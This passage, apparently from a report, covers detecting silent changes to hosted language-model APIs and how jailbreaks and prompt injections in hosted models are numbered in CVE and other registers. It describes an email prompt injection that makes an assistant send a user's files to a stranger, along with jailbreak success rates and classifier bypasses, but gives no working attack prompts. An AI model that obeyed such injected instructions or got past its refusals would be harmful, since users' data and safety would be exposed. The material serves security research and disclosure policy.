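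| "It" | −1.20, −1.18, −1.22, −1.20 | −1.20 | −1.00, −0.98, −1.02, −1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |

S is (0.10 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.15. There are 70 ways to divide eight responses into two groups of four. Only the real division and the same division with the groups swapped give a value as high as 0.15, because every other division mixes March with June and brings the averages closer together. The p-value is therefore 2/70, or about 0.029, and the researcher would report a change at the 5% level. With three requests on each date, there would be only 20 divisions, and the p-value could not fall below 0.10 however much the model had changed.

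The change in this example would be hard to see in the text. The probability of "The" fell from 61% to 55%, and "It" rose from 30% to 37%. At temperature zero, the service would pick "The" on both dates. At temperature 1, a researcher who only counted how often "The" appeared would need about 1,100 answers from each date to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall.

### The TinyChange benchmark

To compare detection methods, Chauvin and colleagues built TinyChange, a collection of 58 altered versions of each of five downloadable models. They fine-tuned some for between 1 and 512 steps, added random noise to the weights of others, and set a share of the weights to zero in others. For each method they calculated the AUC, the probability that it gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

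| Method | AUC | 95% interval | Cost of hourly sampling for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 | 0.864–0.958 | $0.14 |
| Benchmark of 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | 0.802–0.944 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | 0.612–0.731 | $146 |

The costs assume GPT-4.1's prices. The first two intervals overlap considerably, so log probability tracking may not be more accurate overall than the algebra questions, but it is more than 2,000 times cheaper. It also detects smaller changes. It was reliable when the researchers had set about 0.1% of a model's weights to zero, compared with about 6% for the algebra questions and half for Model Equality Testing.

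All three methods had trouble detecting LoRA fine-tuning. In one model, a single LoRA step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than a step of ordinary fine-tuning. This difficulty is worrying because longer LoRA training on harmless examples has substantially weakened refusals in a downloadable model. The benchmark's largest model had 8 billion weights, so it is unclear how well the exact figures apply to leading hosted models.

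### Thirty-seven suspected changes

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 commercial endpoints from ten providers, sending each the letter "x" every hour for up to several months in 2025. With so many tests, they needed a much stricter rule than a p-value below 0.05. They compared each day's 24 responses with the next day's and reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint.

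The researchers found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or about 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 were on models with published weights, which people might expect to be the most stable. The other three were on closed models, two served by Microsoft's Azure and one by xAI. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, though Nebius AI added that it made changes regularly. The researchers therefore had no confirmed list of changes to check their results against.

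They detected no changes on OpenAI's 19 endpoints over a combined 6.9 years of observation. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 3/6.9, or about 0.43 changes per endpoint per year. This bound covers only changes big enough to meet the strict rule.

The snapshot gpt-4o-2024-08-06 showed no detectable change in its log probabilities between June and December 2025, yet Ristea and Mavroudis recorded 129 different system_fingerprint codes from it between March and May 2026. These findings seem to conflict, but they can both be true because the periods do not overlap and OpenAI may have changed its practices in between.

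The two studies also measured different things. One tracked a label for OpenAI's backend, and the other tracked the model's output. If requests rotate among many groups of machines that run the same weights, the label will change constantly, but the average log probabilities will hardly move. Small differences between the machines would make individual responses vary more, but Chauvin and colleagues' rule allows for an endpoint's usual variation. The most likely explanation is that most label changes reflect routine differences between machines. Researchers could test this by recording the label and the log probabilities from the same requests.

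### Services that return only text

Most services do not return log probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues tried all 813 endpoints listed on OpenRouter, a gateway to models from more than 60 providers. Of the 710 that answered, 164 (23%) returned log probabilities. Cai and colleagues report that in March 2025 OpenAI's API returned up to 20 log probabilities per token and Anthropic's returned none.

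Access has also become more complicated for OpenAI's newer models. *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes an error message saying that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, do not support log probabilities. In another forum post, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer reported getting log probabilities from both models with reasoning switched off. A test in that mode may miss changes that affect only the model's reasoning.

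Providers have a security reason to limit this information. The details that help outsiders monitor a model can also help attackers copy part of it, as Carlini and colleagues showed.

For services that return only text, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for prompts on which the model is almost perfectly undecided between two tokens. They call these border inputs. If δ is the gap between the two tokens' logits, the probability of the first token at temperature T is

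1 / (1 + exp(−δ/T))

On a border input, two tokens tie for the highest score, so each has a 50% chance at any temperature above zero. Suppose an update puts the first token's score 0.01 above the second's. At a temperature of 1, the first token's probability rises only to 50.2%, which would take an enormous sample to detect. At a temperature of 0.01 it rises to 73%, and at 0.001 to more than 99.99%. At such low temperatures, a prompt with a clear favourite doesn't reveal the update, because the model picks the same token before and after. The researchers prove that, as the temperature approaches zero, the best possible test becomes ever more sensitive to almost any small change on a border input and useless on any other prompt.

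The researchers find border inputs by sending very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeping those that get more than one answer. Such inputs are fairly easy to find because rounding and small variations in the arithmetic make many near-ties behave like exact ties, which should almost never occur. For each of five border inputs, they collect 50 reference answers and need only three new ones for each later check.

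A rough calculation shows why so few answers are enough. If two tokens are equally likely, three answers to the same prompt agree by chance a quarter of the time, so the chance of agreement on all five prompts is (1/4)⁵, or about one in a thousand. After an update that breaks all five ties, the answers to each prompt will agree every time.

On an extended version of TinyChange, the method reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year. Model Equality Testing, adapted to temperature zero, reached 0.61 at the same cost and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. The researchers found border inputs on up to 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. In a separate trial, they monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and identified lasting changes on eight.

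One of the eight matched a public notice. On 29 January 2026, the hosting company Together AI redirected the name Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different, larger model. A customer who had not read the company's changelog would have had no reason to suspect the change, because the requested name still specified the old model and version.

This method would be difficult to use on some leading models. It requires a temperature at or near zero, which customers cannot set for GPT-6 Astra. It also requires access to the first token the model generates, which can be unavailable when a service hides the model's reasoning. The researchers left out expensive endpoints, so their results provide little evidence about the strongest models. Border inputs are specific to a model, so a researcher may have to find new ones after the model changes.

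Two other text-only methods avoid the search for border inputs. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly ask a model to choose from a short list, such as letters, numbers or colours. Models favour different options, so the pattern of choices works as a fingerprint. The researchers tested 16 models, including the closed models gpt-6-luna and claude-sonnet-5.5, and usually detected when one replaced another. A check took 250 requests and cost between $0.003 and $0.048 on the four models they priced. But replacing a whole model is a much bigger change than most silent updates. For some models, a minor change of settings also triggered an alarm.

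*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that collects 800 very short answers from an endpoint every few hours and compares them with an earlier set. It adds up the evidence from successive comparisons, so a small but lasting change eventually triggers an alarm. In trials on the researchers' own machines, the service detected a new model, quantisation and new serving software at the next check. It took 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

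The team publishes its results online, which could help a researcher who did not collect answers in March. In November 2025, the model Kimi K2 showed no changes on its developer's service but changed at nearly every check on another company's service.

### Changes that reach only some users

During a staged rollout or an A/B test, only some requests reach the new configuration. If a share ρ of requests gets the new distribution Q and the rest get the old distribution P, the outsider sees a mixture:

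(1 − ρ)P + ρQ

When only 10% of requests go to the changed model (ρ = 10%), averages shift a tenth as much as in a full switch, so a test that compares averages needs about 100 times as many answers. Faults can also affect only some users. Chauvin and colleagues recount that in 2025, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone identified them, and at their peak affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

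Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, look for individual answers that the advertised model would have been unlikely to write. They run their own copy of that model and calculate how surprising it finds each token of an answer, measured as the negative of the token's log probability. Each answer then gets a score:

z = (total surprise − expected total surprise) / standard deviation

Honest providers may use different temperatures or other settings, which tend to shift all the scores together. The researchers therefore choose the temperature that brings the scores closest to zero overall, then count the answers that still score above 3. If the scores followed a normal distribution, on average fewer than one in 200 honest answers would score that high. Because honest settings vary, the researchers raise an alarm only when the count exceeds a threshold, which they set between five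 and eight depending on the model and the type of request.

With 200 requests, the test detected a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model and request type. Its false alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 endpoints that the researchers considered honest. Results could depend on who served the substitute. In one case, which used long answers, the substitute was an older release of the same model. The test detected a 10% substitution 69% of the time when a third-party provider served the older release, but it almost never detected even a 25% substitution when the developer's own platform served it.

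The test needs the advertised model's weights, so outsiders cannot use it on a closed model. Miao and colleagues can estimate the size of a mixture from text alone, but only if they already have fingerprints of both models. During a secret rollout, an outsider has a fingerprint of the old configuration at best. Small rollouts of closed models are therefore likely to go unnoticed unless the new version behaves very differently.

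### From a detected change to a reported flaw

None of these tests can show which layer of the served configuration changed. In December 2025, Leshin and colleagues' service detected a change on an endpoint run by the hosting company Parasail. Parasail confirmed that it had moved to another hardware provider after a machine failed. Without that confirmation, outsiders could not have distinguished the move from an update to the weights.

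Filters present the opposite problem, because they can change without affecting the test. A filter that screens requests for jailbreaks should not react to the letter "x" or to a question about favourite colours. A filter that checks completed answers acts too late to affect the first token. OpenAI could therefore have replaced its filters several times in 2025 without any change appearing in Chauvin and colleagues' data. To detect changes in filters, researchers have to include prompts that might trigger them. Model Equality Testing is better suited to this because it accepts any set of prompts and compares longer answers, although it costs more.

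A provider could also recognise the test and evade it. Someone who sends the letter "x" every hour is easy to identify, and the provider could send those requests to the old model and everyone else's to the new one. Chauvin and colleagues think that being caught doing this would damage a provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would. Ristea and Mavroudis consider a more determined provider, which tunes a new configuration to give the old answers to the expected prompts. They recommend disguising tests as ordinary traffic from varied accounts and locations. Evasion is a serious concern for a regulator whose findings could lead to a fine, but a minor one for researchers, because a provider has little reason to go to such trouble over a routine update.

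Someone checking a reported attack has to combine the result of a change test with new attempts at the attack itself.

| | Attack still works | Attack now fails |
|---|---|---|
| Change detected | The weakness survived the change, or the change was unrelated | The provider may have fixed the weakness, blocked one input or stopped the attack by accident |
| No change detected | The original report probably still applies | The test may have missed a new filter, or the two researchers used different methods |

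The table applies only if the attack has been tried enough times to rule out chance. If the attack now fails and the test has detected a change in the model, the researcher still has to try new wordings, because the test cannot show whether the weakness is still there.

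## When does a flaw in a hosted model receive a CVE number?

Flaws in hosted AI services can receive CVE numbers, like flaws in ordinary software. ChatGPT has a CVE record for a web flaw, and Microsoft's Copilot has one for a prompt injection. But OpenAI does not give CVE numbers to jailbreaks, and the CVE rules give it discretion to refuse.

The CVE Program, which runs the list, relies on CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs). A CNA is an organisation, often a software company, that may assign CVE numbers within a stated scope, such as flaws in its own products. Organisations called Roots oversee the CNAs, and a few CNAs of last resort handle flaws that no other CNA covers. MITRE is both a Root and a CNA of last resort.

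### From exclusion to equal treatment

For years, flaws found only in online services could not get a CVE number. The CVE Program (2014) told CNAs not to assign one to such a flaw and to consult MITRE. Version 2.0 of the rules, which took effect at the start of 2018 according to the CVE Program's *CNA Rules Version 2.0 to Take Effect on January 1st* (2017), kept the exclusion. The CVE Program's *CVE Counting Rules*, an extract from the rules of that time, told CNAs not to assign a number if the flaw was only in a service under the vendor's full control, because numbers were for products that customers could install or control.

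This made sense for administrators who used the list to find and update their own copies of a program. A customer of a web-based email service had nothing to update.

Version 3.0 of the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Rules* (2020) allowed a narrow exception from March 2020. The owner of a hosted service could assign a CVE number to a flaw in it if customers or other parties had to act, for example by changing their passwords. No other CNA could number a flaw in that service. If the owner repaired a flaw on its own servers and customers had nothing to do, the flaw could not get a number. Records also had to give the affected or fixed versions, and the rules defined a version as a unique name for a particular revision of the software. An alias such as gpt-4o, which points to different revisions over time, would not have met that definition.

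Version 4.0 of the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) removed both restrictions on hosted services. It also barred CNAs from deciding a case solely on the type of technology. The CVE Board, which governs the list, approved the rules in May 2024, and they took effect that August.

The current version of the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), 4.2.0, has applied since 25 August 2026. It keeps the neutral approach and clarifies how to treat attacks that get past a filter. It also requires every CNA to offer a way to request a number without terms that would prevent publication. A company that accepts reports only through a bug bounty with a secrecy clause may therefore lose its right to decide first whether to assign a number.

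### How the rules decide a case

Suppose a researcher finds that instructions hidden in an email can make a hosted assistant send the user's files to a stranger. A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) first has to decide whether this is a vulnerability. The CVE definition covers harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability, as well as conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate "an explicit or implicit security policy". Sending the files to a stranger harms confidentiality, so the prompt injection qualifies.

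Under Rule 4.2.3, the CNA cannot refuse a number solely because the assistant runs in the cloud or uses AI. It could still refuse for another reason, such as trivial harm.

Under Rule 4.2.2.2, a CNA should disclose a vulnerability and assign it a CVE number if it could cause significant harm, or if people outside the company need to act or assess their own risk. A serious flaw can therefore deserve a number even after the provider has fixed it for everyone. But "should" in these rules marks a recommendation, not a duty, and the CNA judges for itself what counts as significant harm.

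Under rule 4.2.1, a provider that is a CNA normally gets the first chance to assign the number. Once the flaw is public, the provider has 72 hours to respond. If it declines or doesn't respond, a Root must decide whether the flaw is a vulnerability. If so, the Root must have another CNA assign a number within 72 hours of learning of the refusal. These deadlines add up to about six days. The process is shorter if the provider has already published a policy of not assigning numbers to such flaws, because nobody has to wait for its answer.

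A researcher who has not yet published is in a weaker position. If the provider denies that the flaw is a vulnerability, the researcher has to dispute the decision, and the rules set no such deadline for that process. A researcher who wants a CVE number therefore has a reason to publish early, even if the provider has not finished its fix.

The finished CVE record must identify at least one affected product, using information such as names, versions and dates (rule 5.1.3). A CNA can therefore give a date if a hosted service has no version number. If every product in the record exists only as a hosted service, the CNA must add the tag "exclusively-hosted-service" (rule 5.1.11.1).

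### Why jailbreaks fit badly

A jailbreak that produces a forbidden recipe exposes nobody's data and leaves the service running. It violates the provider's policy on what the model may write, but a CNA has to decide whether that is a security policy. If a provider calls something a vulnerability in its own product, rule 4.1.1 recommends that other CNAs agree. The rules do not require them to agree when a provider says something is not a vulnerability, but a CNA with no inside knowledge of the model may hesitate to overrule the provider.

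A further obstacle is Rule 4.1.6, in which the CVE Program recommends against treating a way around "inherently imperfect detection or exploit mitigation techniques" as a vulnerability. The program may have had products such as virus scanners in mind, since people expect a scanner to miss some viruses. The same reasoning applies easily to the classifiers that screen requests to a hosted model, so a researcher who gets past one in 2% of attempts has found the kind of imperfection the rule describes.

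The rule gives two examples of exceptions. The first is a specific vulnerability in how a company built the filter, such as a coding error that leaves some requests unchecked. The second is a technique that is "fundamentally ineffective". The best jailbreak against the March 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5 worked 99.8% of the time, so that model's refusals may qualify under the second exception, but the rule sets no threshold. It is also unclear whether refusals learned in training count as a detection technique.

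If a CNA has made a reasonable effort and still cannot decide, rule 4.4.3 recommends assigning a number so that people can at least discuss the issue. A determined researcher could use that rule to seek a number for a jailbreak. The CNA would then have to work out how many numbers to assign.

CNAs give separate numbers to flaws that a supplier could fix separately. This usually works for ordinary code, because each flaw has its own faulty lines. But a filter can block one wording of a jailbreak and miss another, so every wording might need its own number. If the CNA instead treats the model's underlying weakness as the vulnerability, a single number could cover hundreds of attacks, and the provider might never be able to declare the weakness fixed.

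Products that share vulnerable code share a CVE number. Models from different companies generally have different weights, so under the CVE rules a jailbreak that works on several of them would probably get a separate number for each model, even if the wording of the attack is identical.

### CVE-2025-43714, a web flaw in ChatGPT

An ordinary web flaw avoids these difficulties and shows how well a CVE record can work for a hosted service when nobody disputes the type of flaw. SVG is a text-based image format whose files can contain web page code. According to the CVE Program's *CVE-2025-43714* (2025), ChatGPT displayed such files directly in the page "through 2025-03-30" instead of as plain text. An attacker could use this to insert web content into what the user saw.

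MITRE assigned the number and published the record on 19 May 2025. It entered "n/a" for the vendor, product and version in the machine-readable structured fields. The name ChatGPT and the date appear only in the written description. The current rules permit this because the description can supply required information missing from the structured fields. MITRE did not add the hosted-service tag. The record's only outside reference is a post on Medium.

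The US National Vulnerability Database, which adds details to CVE records, filled some of the gaps. A copy of its entry in GCVE's *FKIE_CVE-2025-43714* (2025) names OpenAI as the vendor and ChatGPT as the product, and gives 2025-03-30 in the field for the last affected version. The Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE's page on the flaw, *CVE-2025-43714* (2025), has the same date in its table of vulnerable versions. The date had first appeared in a sentence, but a computer reading these fields would treat it as the name of a release.

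A user can do very little with that version field, because someone who opens ChatGPT in a browser has no version number to check against it. The date in the field, 30 March 2025, has passed, but that does not prove that OpenAI has fixed the flaw. "Through" a date may mean that the flaw ended then, or only that somebody last observed it then, and the record has no field to distinguish the two.

The range also has no start date. Read literally, it includes every version of ChatGPT up to that day, although OpenAI may have introduced the faulty display long after the product launched. A company therefore cannot use the record to find out whether its staff were exposed in January 2025.

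A user can still test the service directly by asking ChatGPT to show a harmless SVG file and checking whether an image or text appears. The test is easy to set up from the description alone, but it only shows how ChatGPT behaves today, not how it behaved in March 2025.

The Log4Shell record was also unclear about the last affected version, but anyone could identify it by testing the Log4j releases, whereas nobody outside OpenAI can test ChatGPT as it was on 30 March 2025.

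Future records may lack even the date. The security policy newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) reports that the National Vulnerability Database now adds details only to selected records, giving priority to flaws that attackers are known to exploit and those that affect critical infrastructure or the US government. The record for a flaw like this one may therefore contain only what the CNA entered.

### What suppliers choose to number

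Cloud companies used to disclose flaws they had fixed only if customers had to act. In June 2024, Microsoft announced in a post, *Toward greater transparency*, that it would assign CVE numbers to critical flaws in its cloud services even if customers have nothing to install or do. It noted that a flaw has to meet only one of the two conditions in the new rule 4.2.2.2. It also added a column to its security guide showing whether customers have to act, so that they can pick out the flaws that need their attention.

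A prompt injection flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works with a company's emails and documents, received the number CVE-2025-32711 under this policy. According to the record reproduced by GCVE (2025), the flaw allowed an outsider to obtain information over a network through "Ai command injection". Microsoft published the record on 11 June 2025 with the hosted-service tag and rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. The record's version field contains only a hyphen.

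Microsoft reserved the CVE number on 9 April 2025, so it probably knew of the flaw by then. A code in the record's severity score shows that an official fix existed when Microsoft published the record two months later, but the fix may have reached users at any time in between. Microsoft has said that it uses the hosted-service tag to mean that customers need not act, but the CVE rules define the tag only by where the product runs. A flaw in a hosted service could therefore carry the tag and still require customers to replace a stolen password.

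Google adopted a similar policy later in 2024. The CVE Board (2024) discussed Google's "No Action CVEs" at its December meeting and noted that Google was following Microsoft's example. Board members worried that other CNAs would misunderstand what they were now required to do.

OpenAI, which is a CNA for its own products, is much more restrictive. Under the policy it published on 20 November 2025, it generally assigns CVE numbers to flaws in software that it distributes, including those that users have to fix themselves (OpenAI, 2025). It generally does not reserve numbers for "server-side issues". The policy excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses, which have separate reporting channels. It also covers only flaws found outside OpenAI's standard internal security processes, so a weakness that its own staff discover and repair may leave no CVE record either.

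A blanket refusal to number hosted flaws would be hard to reconcile with rule 4.2.3, which lists "cloud" among the technologies it covers. The word "generally" gives OpenAI some room, and rule 4.2.1 explicitly allows for a CNA that announces in advance that it will not assign numbers, in which case a Root decides instead. OpenAI can decline to assign a number to a public flaw in ChatGPT, but it cannot stop another CNA from assigning one.

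Google had already done this a few months before the policy appeared. The CVE Program's *CVE-2025-7021* (2025) concerns Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses a web browser for its customers. A malicious website could fill the screen with fake browser controls and trick the user into typing a password. Google assigned the number and entered "SaaS" as the affected version. Under the 2020 rules, neither Google nor MITRE could have assigned CVE numbers to these flaws in OpenAI's services, because neither owned the services.

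| Record | Service | Numbered by | Version field | Hosted-service tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-43714 | ChatGPT | MITRE | n/a | No |
| CVE-2025-7021 | OpenAI Operator | Google | SaaS | No |
| CVE-2025-32711 | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Microsoft | - | Yes |

None of the three version fields identifies a version. Only the Copilot record has the tag, so a search for the tag would undercount flaws in hosted AI services.

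Anthropic became a CNA on 28 July 2026, according to *Anthropic's CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* (Callahan, 2026). Its scope covers software, services and open-source projects that it develops, maintains or distributes. Because the scope includes services, flaws in Anthropic's hosted models could receive CVE numbers. But the scope only defines which products are covered, so Anthropic still has to decide whether a jailbreak of Claude counts as a vulnerability.

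AI companies also find many flaws in other people's software, and the CVE Program has designed a six-month trial for these companies. The *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* requires participants to provide reproducible evidence, point to the product's repository or download, and give the most usable version information they can, such as a range of releases. A closed hosted model has no download and often no visible releases. Participants also may not assign CVE numbers to flaws in another CNA's products, so Anthropic, for example, could not use the trial to number a flaw it found in a hosted OpenAI model.

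### The withdrawn Convercent records

CNAs do not always apply the newer rules as intended. Two flaws in Convercent, a hosted service unrelated to AI, received the numbers CVE-2025-34411 and CVE-2025-34412, but both records were later withdrawn. A contributor to the Full Disclosure mailing list then complained that the flaws had lost their eligibility even though they were real and the vendor had acknowledged them.

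Art Manion, a member of the CVE Board, replied that CNAs can assign numbers to flaws in cloud-only software. For a time, only the provider could do so, but the current rules had removed that restriction. Manion thought it would have been acceptable, and even preferable, to keep the two records and add the hosted-service tag.

This was one board member's view on a mailing list, but rule 4.2.3 supports it if hosting was the only reason for the withdrawal. The case is discouraging for researchers who study hosted models, because a flaw in Convercent's website is far easier to classify than a jailbreak, and its finder still could not rely on keeping the CVE number.

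### NVIDIA's case against CVEs for models

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that flaws in models usually should not receive CVE numbers. NVIDIA holds that the exploitable weaknesses lie in the software that loads a model's weights, handles users' sessions and controls the model's inputs and outputs. It compares a model to a database behind a badly written website. An attacker who uses the website to read the database piece by piece is exploiting the website, because the database is answering queries as designed.

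NVIDIA proposes asking, for any suggested model CVE, whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is specific enough to this model that a number would help users find and fix it. NVIDIA answers no to both in almost all cases, since any model with unrestricted access is open to jailbreaks, extraction and similar attacks. The one exception is a model whose training data an attacker has poisoned to plant a backdoor, because the resulting weights are a distinct, compromised object that people can track.

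Some of the evidence fits this argument well. After Carlini and colleagues extracted the last layer of two OpenAI models, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs but did not change the models. A record for that flaw would naturally have named the API. The CVE Program's AI Working Group leans the same way, stressing that most issues arise in applications of models and not in the models themselves. In October 2025, the CVE Board (2025) heard that the group had drafted a playbook on when to number AI flaws, covering prompt injection and model files that run hidden code when a program loads them. The playbook was still a draft, and members had not decided whether to publish it as a white paper or a blog post.

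The comparison with a database is less convincing for jailbreaks. Databases aren't built to judge whether a query is harmful, but AI companies put a lot of effort into training their models to refuse harmful requests. A model that complies with one has failed at something its developer trained it to do. NVIDIA argues that the model is applying its parameters as trained. But a program with a coding error also runs exactly as written, and the error still gets a CVE number.

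NVIDIA's second question is harder to dismiss. All models may be vulnerable to jailbreaks, but some can be much more vulnerable than others. In Franco's tests, persuasive rewrites succeeded far more often on Fable 5.1 than on Fable 5. A company choosing between the two would want to know this. But a CVE record is a poor way to express the difference, because it marks a product as affected, unaffected or unknown, and both models are affected.

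For prompt injection, the dispute depends on whether developers can use a model safely. Under Rule 4.2.14, when products are vulnerable because they rely on another product's functions, each product that uses those functions insecurely gets its own number, unless there is no secure way to use them, in which case one number covers all the products. NVIDIA's position depends on a careful application being able to control access and screen the model's inputs and outputs. Someone who believes that no application can reliably keep a model from following hidden instructions would have grounds to ask for one number for the model itself.

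NVIDIA's dividing line is hard to apply to hosted models. A person who jailbreaks ChatGPT cannot tell which layer failed, and OpenAI controls all of them. Naming the whole product in the CVE record would avoid the need to guess. Even NVIDIA's exception for poisoned weights works best with downloadable models, because a customer who suspected a backdoor in a hosted model would have no file to check.

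The CVE list contained a record about a machine learning model several years before this debate. CVE-2019-20634 concerns an email filter from the security company Proofpoint, which put its scores in the headers of messages. Attackers could collect these scores to train a copy of the filter's model, then use the copy to design emails that the real filter would rate more favourably. Both sides could cite this record, because the attack copied a model and exploited how it scored emails, but depended on the product revealing those scores, which is where NVIDIA would place the flaw. The record lists the product as affected through 8 September 2019, so MITRE's list was already using a date instead of a version.

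Such records remain a small part of the list. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used a system of AI agents to sort about 128,000 records from 2021 to 2025. The system classed about 2,000 of them (1.57%) as relevant to AI. Two thirds of these were traditional flaws in the software that AI systems depend on. Attacks on AI itself made up roughly 670 of the records sorted (0.52%), and their disclosure increased from 2024.

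Because the share is so small, a low rate of classification errors could greatly inflate it. If the agents had wrongly classified 0.5% of the other records as attacks on AI, about 630 of the 670 would be errors. The study also counts downloadable and hosted products together. Its counts do not measure how often people find flaws in hosted models, because a jailbreak that OpenAI handles as a safety issue never reaches the CVE list.

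## How do other registers index flaws in hosted models?

Several registers accept jailbreaks, which rarely get a CVE number. The registers differ in what they count as one entry, and they often identify a hosted model only by its product name and a date.

### AVID, CERT/CC and 0DIN

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) is a public list run by a US non-profit. In 2026 its maintainers rebuilt it around general-purpose AI, including hosted models. Majumdar's *What's New in AVID* counts 277 new reports in that release. AVID's *Database* distinguishes a report, which covers one occurrence, from a vulnerability, which is a recurring failure. AVID sorts reports into four types by the strength of their evidence, from an "Issue", based on one or a few samples, to a "Detection", a measurement that passes a threshold or statistical test.

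One report, AVID-2026-R0067, describes a jailbreak that affected 19 models. AVID (2026) lists a test score between 50 and 95 for each model, the temperature used (0.7) and the report date (19 February 2026). It does not include the number of attempts or whether any provider has fixed the flaw. GPT-4o scored 64, but readers cannot tell which of its snapshots the testers used. The version number in the report, 0.3.3, is for AVID's entry, not for any of the models.

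Some AVID reports are more precise. One from March 2026 names the model's developer (OpenAI), the company that served it (Together AI) and the number of trials (AVID, 2026). The model, gpt-oss-20b, passed one check in all six attempts and another in five. One failure in six attempts is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from under 1% to 64%, so readers mainly learn from the number of trials that they shouldn't rely on the score. Because gpt-oss-20b is downloadable, anyone can run the scan again with more attempts.

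The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which also published a notice about Log4Shell, covered two jailbreaks in a single note, VU#667211. *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) lists eight services affected by the first jailbreak, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and seven affected by the second. It gives no model versions or trial counts, but it shows when CERT/CC notified each company. Most had 50 days' notice before publication, while X, listed as the company behind Grok, had 17.

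The note also gives each company a status, but the statuses are not very informative. Six of the seven companies are listed as "Unknown" for both jailbreaks because CERT/CC had received no statement from them. DeepSeek is listed as "Not Affected" for the first jailbreak, although the note includes its service among those affected. DeepSeek had replied that it considered the finding a traditional jailbreak and not an architectural vulnerability, so it was disputing the classification, not whether the jailbreak worked. Microsoft has no status, although its Copilot is on the list of affected services. CERT/CC wrote that various vendors had changed their services to prevent the jailbreak, but did not name them.

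Mozilla founded 0DIN, a bug bounty programme for AI models, in 2024. Its *Multiple Model Guardrail Jailbreak* entry with the case number beginning 9b51c324 lists eight models, including GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini. The disclosure date is 15 July 2025 and the publication date is 27 July 2026, 377 days later. The public entry shows no fix status.

| Entry | How it identifies the system | Dates | Number of trials | Current status |
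|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVID-2026-R0067 | 19 model names | Reported | Not given | Not given |
| CERT/CC VU#667211 | Eight service names | Notified, published, revised | Not given | One per listed company, mostly "Unknown" |
| 0DIN 9b51c324 | Eight model names | Disclosed, published | Not given | Not given |

0DIN holds more information than it publishes. According to 0DIN's *Jailbreak Feed*, paying customers can see the prompts, the models' responses, and scores for how reliably each attack works. 0DIN's *Public Disclosures* shows 92 reports and hides another 795. Restricting access to working prompts is sensible while models are still vulnerable to them, but it prevents most researchers from checking the findings.

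### Registers of incidents

The AI Incident Database catalogues events in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or came close to it. Editors give each event an incident ID and attach source documents to it, so ten articles about one event belong to one entry. In 2024 the database had over 750 incidents and more than 3,000 reports, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). Because the event identifies the incident, an entry doesn't need a model version to identify it. This suits public accountability but is less useful to someone who wants to repeat an attack. A jailbreak that was found in a test and harmed nobody would fit the database's separate category of "issue", which covers alleged harm that has yet to occur or be detected.

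MITRE also collects reports of AI incidents through ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared 12 reporting systems and found that MITRE's form was the longest, with 53 fields, 15 of them required. AVID required 6 fields, the AI Incident Database 7, 0DIN 9 and CERT/CC 13. MITRE's system was also one of three that had no way to make a report public, so its detailed records may be of little help to outsiders.

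AI developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a flaw they need to know the model, its version, how the reporter accessed it (for example, through the website or the API) and the reporter's location. Most of the 12 systems asked only for the model's name or left the other details to a free-text box. Providers are partly responsible for hidden versions, but the registers also don't ask for details that a reporter may have.

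### Is one attack on eight models one entry or eight?

CERT/CC and 0DIN each used one entry for an attack on eight services or models, whereas the CVE rules would probably require a separate number for each model. AVID has one report for a jailbreak that affected 19 models, but it files automated scanner results separately for each model and each test. One release of the model Kimi K2 has at least 51 reports. AVID also files a report when a model passes most of a test, as gpt-oss-20b did, so the number of reports is a poor measure of how vulnerable a model is.

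An attack that works across companies is easier to recognize in a single entry than in eight separate ones, but separate entries make it easier to record that one company has fixed the flaw and another has not. CERT/CC's format has both advantages because one note lists a status for each company, although most of the statuses in this case were unknown.

AVID's two levels could also solve the problem by linking 19 reports to one vulnerability. But Majumdar writes that AVID will not add new vulnerabilities for now, because people working on AI security have not agreed on what an AI vulnerability is. The pause is a reasonable way to avoid a premature definition, but it means AVID is not adding the entries that would connect related reports.

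The registers also copy from one another. AVID's report on the 19 models uses 0DIN's test results, and many of its other reports repeat CVE records. Adding up the registers' totals would therefore count some flaws two or three times.

### Is an attack that works after a fix a new flaw?

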